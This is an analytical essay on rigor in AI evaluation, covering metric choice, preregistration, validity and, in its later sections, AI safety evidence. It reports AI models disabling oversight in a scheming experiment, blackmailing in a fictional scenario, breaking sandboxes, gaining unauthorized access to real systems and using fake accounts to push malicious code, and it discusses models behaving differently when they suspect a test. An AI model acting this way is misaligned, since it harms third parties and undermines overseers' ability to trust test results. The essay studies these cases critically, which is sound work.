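Olteanu and colleagues illustrate reporting rigor with recommender systems, which predict what users will like. Suppose user A has rated 90 films and users B and C have rated five each. A team tests two systems, X and Y, by counting how many of these 100 ratings each predicts correctly.

| | Ratings | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90 | 81 correct (90%) | 72 correct (80%) |
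| User B | 5 | 2 correct (40%) | 4 correct (80%) |
| User C | 5 | 2 correct (40%) | 4 correct (80%) |
| **Average over ratings** | | **85%** | **80%** |
| **Average over users** | | **57%** | **80%** |

X wins if every rating counts equally, because it gets 85 out of 100 right, but Y wins if every user counts equally, because X's average is then (90 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 57%. Both calculations are valid, and a company that earns most of its money from heavy users might prefer X, while one trying to keep new customers should probably prefer Y. The team could also average over films, which would give an obscure documentary as much weight as a hit. Olteanu and colleagues point out that each average reflects a different idea of performance, so a team that reports "accuracy" without saying which average it used has also left its construct vague.

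Error bars can mislead in a similar way. If a system is right 95% of the time for half of its 10,000 users and 55% of the time for the rest, its average accuracy is 75%, and with so many users the standard error is only 0.2 percentage points. A reader who sees a tiny error bar may assume the system works about equally well for everyone. Reporting the standard deviation between users, 20 points, would correct that impression.

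Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for different groups or kinds of case, as the rows for A, B and C do. It shows that X works a little better for the heavy user and much worse for the light users. But researchers must still choose the groups, and small groups give unreliable figures. For example, one more correct prediction would raise X's accuracy for B from 40% to 60%. Olteanu and colleagues recommend that researchers justify how they divide the results and consult people who know the subject.

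In preregistration, researchers write down before a study what they will do and what they expect to find. Without it, the team that built X can wait for the results and pick the average that makes X look better. If the team has already committed to averaging over users, it must report that Y won or explain why it changed its mind. Olteanu and colleagues follow the common view that preregistration is for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, and that exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, doesn't need it.

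Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues against requiring preregistration. Researchers can reuse data and still draw valid inferences if their statistics account for the reuse, and much of machine learning has advanced through repeated exploration of shared datasets. Reviewers also may not check the preregistered plans. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. Hullman also coauthored a paper on preregistration for predictive models, which Olteanu and colleagues cite, so the disagreement is mainly about mandates.

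*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system to help people interpret scores reported without context, such as those on a company's blog. The system combines available information about a model, a benchmark and a test run into one record. It traces each score through five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, it shows that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of a benchmark called MATH-500. The cards also flag missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores, and show whether the developer or someone else reported the result.

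Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

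These figures suggest that readers often can't check a published score, let alone interpret it. The cards show what information is missing, but if nobody published the separate results for B and C, a card could not recover them. Reuel and colleagues also leave preregistration to other systems, so a card might show that a team averaged over ratings but not that it chose this average after seeing the results.

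### Interpretative rigor: what the results support

Interpretative rigor concerns the step from findings to claims. Claims can be descriptive (a system solves certain problems) or prescriptive (a school should use it instead of a tutor). Olteanu and colleagues ask whether the evidence makes an interpretation credible, but they do not require that different people would all have reached it independently.

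Their example comes from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). A system does well on a benchmark of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might conclude that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Researchers can directly observe accuracy on textbook questions, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The table shows what each conclusion depends on.

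| Facet | "It can solve textbook linear algebra" | "It reasons like a human expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic and normative | Olympiad problems draw on the skills that the textbook requires | AI can reach human-level reasoning, and there is agreement on what would show it |
| Conceptual | It is clear which textbook, and what counts as a correct answer | "Mathematical reasoning" and "human expert" have clear definitions |
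| Methodological | The system solved the problems and did not recall the answers | The benchmark measures reasoning, including the parts that matter most to experts |
| Reporting | There is a separate score for linear algebra | There are scores by type of problem, and comparable scores for experts |

Salaudeen and colleagues think the textbook conclusion may be reasonable, because Olympiad problems often involve advanced techniques, including linear algebra. This seems too generous. Olympiad problems mostly call for ingenuity with school mathematics, and a student could win a gold medal without ever computing an eigenvalue. The inference therefore depends on a doubtful assumption about Olympiad problems, but anyone can check the conclusion by giving the system the textbook questions.

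The conclusion about human experts cannot be checked so simply. Salaudeen and colleagues note that human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and an Olympiad score provides little evidence about these. Bean and colleagues make a similar point about GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning.

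Olteanu and colleagues recommend that researchers consider two further kinds of validity before making a claim. Internal validity is whether a study's design supports its finding. It fails, for example, if the test problems were in the training data. External validity is whether the finding holds in other settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives examples of both from experiments comparing people with and without AI access. If people in the group without access secretly use a chatbot, the study loses internal validity. If all the participants are experienced AI users doing a short artificial task, the result may not apply to beginners at work.

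A weak inference can still have a true conclusion. Suppose a system with a high Olympiad score later proves a conjecture that has been open for decades, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The proof would be much better evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning than the Olympiad score, because proving open conjectures is what expert mathematicians try to do.

The proof wouldn't justify the original inference, which relied on evidence that couldn't support it. But a gap between a benchmark and a claim shows only that the benchmark doesn't establish the claim. Treating the claim as false would be another failure of interpretative rigor.

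### Is this only validity under another name?

Olteanu and colleagues distinguish their conception of rigor from validity, which researchers in psychology and education have studied for decades. They argue that many of their concerns, particularly the epistemic, normative, conceptual and interpretative ones, come before anyone can ask about validity or are needed to establish it. They give the example of a system that captures a construct exactly as its developers defined it, although other people contest the definition.

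This example is weaker than it looks, because measurement researchers already argue about definitions. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish the broad background concept, the systematized concept a study adopts, the measuring instrument and the measurements. They complain that machine learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. In the 2025 version, they add that the framework lets people with different perspectives take part in debates about concepts. Blodgett, Wang and Barocas worked on both this framework and *Rigor in AI*.

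Consequential validity also covers some of normative rigor. In discussing consequential validity, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether an emphasis on Olympiad problems could lead AI developers to overlook other reasoning skills. Olteanu and colleagues would ask this too, since it concerns which problems deserve attention.

The reply is weakest for interpretative rigor. Salaudeen and colleagues, following educational testing, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. For test scores, validity in this sense is almost the same as interpretative rigor. Interpretation also comes after measurement, and Olteanu and colleagues themselves recommend attending to internal and external validity to improve it.

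The reply is stronger where there is no measurement to validate. A mathematician deciding which theorem to prove isn't measuring anything, but still chooses what to assume and what matters. A hospital that consults simulated nurses might draw only valid conclusions about what real nurses want and still deny them a part in the decision. The six facets cover more than validity, though the difference is smaller than Olteanu and colleagues suggest. Someone evaluating an existing benchmark will probably get more help from the literature on validity, which supplies specific tests like those Desai and colleagues used, but that literature is less useful for deciding whether to build the benchmark at all.

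### When checks become signals

Hullman raises a different problem in the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026). Conferences receive so many papers that reviewers have begun to use AI, and researchers have proposed tools that would check papers for signs of quality, such as preregistration or results that replicate. Hullman has little objection to tools that catch plagiarism or fake citations. But if passing a check improves a paper's chances, authors will work on passing it and spend less effort on theory and exploratory work, which don't help a paper pass. Hullman calls this "rigor signaling".

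Hullman draws on economic theory about incentives and on criticism of earlier scientific reforms, but does not measure how AI researchers respond to such checks. Still, the point that a signal can be present without the quality it is meant to indicate is well supported. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may beat its rivals every time someone repeats the experiment. A signal's value also depends on what reviewers want to know. In a calculation based on psychology studies, Hullman found that a successful replication helped to identify results with a high signal-to-noise ratio, but not results that had the direction of the effect right.

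Olteanu and colleagues also worry about methodological standards, citing a hypothesis that researchers in fields with established standards follow good practices more often but report doing so less often. They also warn against presenting a "kitchen sink" of metrics and methods. A table of 40 metrics can look thorough even if the team never asked which of them suited its purpose. Olteanu and colleagues therefore want researchers to explain their choices, including any constraints on computing power or access to participants.

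If Hullman's argument is right, this remedy could fail in the same way. If reviewers reward explanations, authors will supply them, and a language model can write a plausible justification for 40 metrics in seconds. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers include a completed checklist with their papers and explain every item they skipped. The checklist could help a careful team notice a problem, but careless developers could fill it in after finishing the work.

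Even so, Hullman and Olteanu's team agree on much. Hullman fears that automated checks will draw effort away from stronger theory, external validity and the choice of what to measure, all of which the broader conception of rigor is meant to encourage. Hullman also wants developers of review tools to state what each signal is meant to indicate and under what assumptions, much as Olteanu's team wants researchers to make their choices explicit. Hullman's criticism applies most strongly to a short list of automated checks, but it would also apply to the six facets if a conference turned each into a required statement.

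## What the framework asks of claims about AI safety

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and many study severe harms that have not happened yet. Much of their evidence comes from invented situations or from tests that developers run on their own systems. Drawing conclusions about the real world from such evidence can require many further assumptions.

### What Olteanu and colleagues say about AI safety

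In their discussion of epistemic rigor, Olteanu and colleagues warn that a research community can become "self-referential" and develop its own terminology, source texts and knowledge claims. They don't say which community they mean, and they never accuse AI safety by name of lacking rigor, but three of the works they cite in that passage are about AI safety.

In their ethnography *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good), the long-term future and threats to human existence have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The study describes the people who make claims about AI safety but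 does not settle whether those claims are true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the ethnography sets no minimum standards for research, and proposes some, such as requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can challenge the results.

Another is a statement about a letter that three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee sent in December 2023 to NIST, which was about to fund safety research. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office (2023), in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, quotes their complaint that findings in the field are often self-referential and "lack the quality that comes from revision" after criticism by experts. Olteanu and colleagues shorten this to "lack [quality]" in their preprint. This is a small lapse in reporting rigor, because the legislators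 were complaining that one source of quality was missing, while the shortened version suggests that the findings are poor in general.

The statement gives no examples. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed safety research, so at least some of the field's work faces outside criticism. But the review leaves out preprints and forums such as LessWrong, and acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

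The legislators also complained of disagreement about the field's scope and definitions, and this complaint has more support. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field. Under that definition, most responsible AI research would count as AI safety.

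The third work is *The need for scientific rigor in AI safety research*, a 2024 essay by MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Olteanu and colleagues cite it where they say that researchers who neglect earlier literature cast doubt on whether they have made progress.

Elsewhere, Olteanu and her colleagues list "value alignment" among contested constructs and mention that "mechanistic interpretability", the study of how neural networks work inside, has several competing meanings. Their concern about research motivated by "hypothetical, speculative settings" would apply to many safety experiments. They may well have had some of these in mind, but they don't say so.

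### Ape language and AI scheming

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, make a more direct criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to earlier attempts to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimp named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who worked with apes wrote down the most impressive moments and rarely asked how often such moments would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had high hopes for his own chimp, Nim, then documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" used 16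 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Nim might have learned only that a lot of signing brought food.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in scheming research, and most of them fall under more than one facet:

| Complaint | Facets |
|---|---|
| Researchers attribute human traits to AI systems | Conceptual, if the term assumes a motive; interpretative, if the conclusion does |
| They rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions | Methodological; also reporting, if they publish only the most striking transcripts |
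| They have no clear theory of what would count as scheming | Conceptual; also interpretative, since they cannot rule out duller explanations |
| They have strong incentives to find the effect | Normative |

In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve the goal at all costs. The model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, and that it could still achieve its own goal by, for example, disabling an oversight mechanism. Models sometimes did so. This might show scheming to protect the goal, or obedience to a very emphatic instruction. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by repeating the experiment without the words "at all costs".

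Summerfield and colleagues give several reasons to think scheming is possible: training can reward the wrong behavior, the training data is full of human plots, and models already set themselves subgoals that nobody specified. They argue that the evidence was too weak for strong claims either way, and that the risk deserves better research because it is serious.

### The case for studying invented situations

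Safety researchers can reply that some harms, such as a model sabotaging a power grid, have to be studied before they occur. An invented case can also show that a behavior is possible. In a fictional scenario that Summerfield and colleagues mention, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed the employee. That one result is enough to show, without a control group, that a model can produce blackmail. Researchers would need a control group to explain why the model did it, and realistic sampling to estimate how often it would happen in an office.

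This defense works only if the example is clear. The ape researchers' anecdotes did not show even that apes could use language, because a sign that a trainer had prompted was not an instance of language.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that holding regulation to too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Hadfield-Menell has also called for rigor in safety research. The two positions are compatible because a scientist who says that models scheme needs evidence that they do, while a government may have good reason to prepare for something that is only possible.

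Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, think that speculation about existential risk is itself harmful, because it hinders the regulation of AI's current harms. They want less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how AI is embedded in society. This objection is about priorities and belongs under normative rigor, so better experiments wouldn't answer it.

Events in 2026 made the invented situations seem more realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

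These cases show that behavior in a supposedly hypothetical setting can harm real people. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. They are also poor evidence of scheming, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute comes closer. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer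 into approving malicious code.

That behavior was covert and strategic. But if Mythos 5 was still trying to capture the flag, it was using deception to pursue a goal its testers had given it. Whether this counts as scheming depends on whether "misaligned" describes only the goal or also the means, and researchers should settle that before counting cases.

### When attack success rates are comparable

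Safety testers often attack an AI system with prompts designed to make it misbehave, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between these rates are unsound. (Solon Barocas coauthored both this paper and *Rigor in AI*.)

Suppose one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. These rates describe the attacks that the testers ran. To say that the first method is better in general, the testers must treat both rates as estimates of an underlying quantity, called an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make the comparison meaningful.

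Conceptual coherence means that the estimands, the quantities being estimated, are comparable. A medical researcher wouldn't compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, and a larger sample would not make them comparable. For attacks on AI systems, the estimand depends on the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions, such as how many tries the attacker gets.

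The number of tries alone can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, the rate is 10% for one try and about 88% for twenty. Two laboratories could correctly report these different figures for the same attack on the same system.

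The second condition is measurement validity. Testers want to know whether a response meets the criteria for success, but they record the verdict of a judge, often another language model, and that verdict may be wrong. If the judge misses more of one system's harmful responses than another's, the first system will look safer than it is.

An audit by Microsoft researchers shows how much results can depend on the judge. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested three models for deception in conversation. They used their auditing pipeline, also called ASSERT, in which researchers define the construct and review the definition before measuring anything. The table shows the share of each model's conversations that each judge found compliant with the rules against deception, so higher is better.

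| Judge | Score for GPT-5.5 | Score for Opus 4.7 | Score for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is. Every judge scored the same 120 conversations per model under the same written rules, so a clear definition did not stop the ranking from depending on the judge. Even though GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same score, they disagreed about 26 of its 120 conversations. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors.

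Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a release decision should probably not depend on a gap between systems' results if reasonable changes to the measurement could shift those results by more than the gap.

### Anthropic's "low" risk rating for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Olteanu and colleagues wrote before that rating and have not assessed it. The application of their six questions below is this report's own.

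In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security (November 2026) reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

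**Epistemic.** Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers earlier models, bases such a rating on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports partly with its experience of previous models. That experience now includes the incidents. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

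**Normative.** No test can determine how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. Outside evaluators can help, but only if they assess the relevant risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, which is a different risk. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

**Conceptual.** Using a password from outside the sandbox differs from unsafe high-stakes behavior. A model might take a password just to finish its task, and a model could quietly sabotage its overseers' research without ever taking one. The 3.1% figure therefore measures only part of what the rating covers.

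**Methodological.** The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that the newer model breaks this rule less often in this test. The weakened sandbox makes misbehavior easier, so the rate might be lower behind working barriers. But a model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

**Reporting.** According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to interpret the other figures.

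**Interpretative.** The 96% figure comes from a different test, but suppose it also applied to the sandbox scenarios. Let *x* be the rate of misbehavior when the model suspects a test and *y* the rate when it doesn't. Then 0.96*x* + 0.04*y* = 0.031. If suspicion makes no difference, both rates are 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, *y* is 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, *y* is zero. The sandbox result alone is compatible with all of these.

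The 78% is an extreme case, not an estimate, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. The four incidents suggest that suspicion could also make behavior worse, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

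The 96% figure therefore weakens the inference from how the model behaves in tests to how it behaves in use. But Anthropic also supports the rating by arguing in the *Risk Report* that several kinds of catastrophic harm are likely to be mitigated even if a model misbehaves, which could be true whatever the sandbox rate is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call. The rating may well be correct, but the 3.1% figure supports it less than it seems to.

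### Claims that a risk is negligible

Someone who says that a risk is negligible also has to show that the evidence supports that claim. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious cases, or about one in 120 million. A skeptic might cite this rate as proof that such behavior almost never happens.

That would be a mistake, because a model can't break into a real system without a connection to one. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs such as public web addresses. In the British test, where the model had internet access, it took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs. The two figures come from different tests of different behavior, and neither is the rate in ordinary use.

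A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's original scan of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set from runs with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent tests, its true rate of harmful acts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 such tests, that is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 harmful acts a day in a system used a million times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, the results may be little evidence of what it does outside testing.

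The other facets apply too. A critic who defines scheming as conscious plotting will find very little of it, because nobody knows how to detect consciousness in a model. A company that wants to release a product has as much reason to see no danger as an ambitious researcher has to see one. *Lessons from a Chimp* doesn't support the claim that AI models never scheme. Terrace refuted the claims about Nim by recording every interaction and counting the signs, not by pointing out that the claims rested on anecdotes. Anyone who wants to show that models don't scheme would need evidence of that kind.
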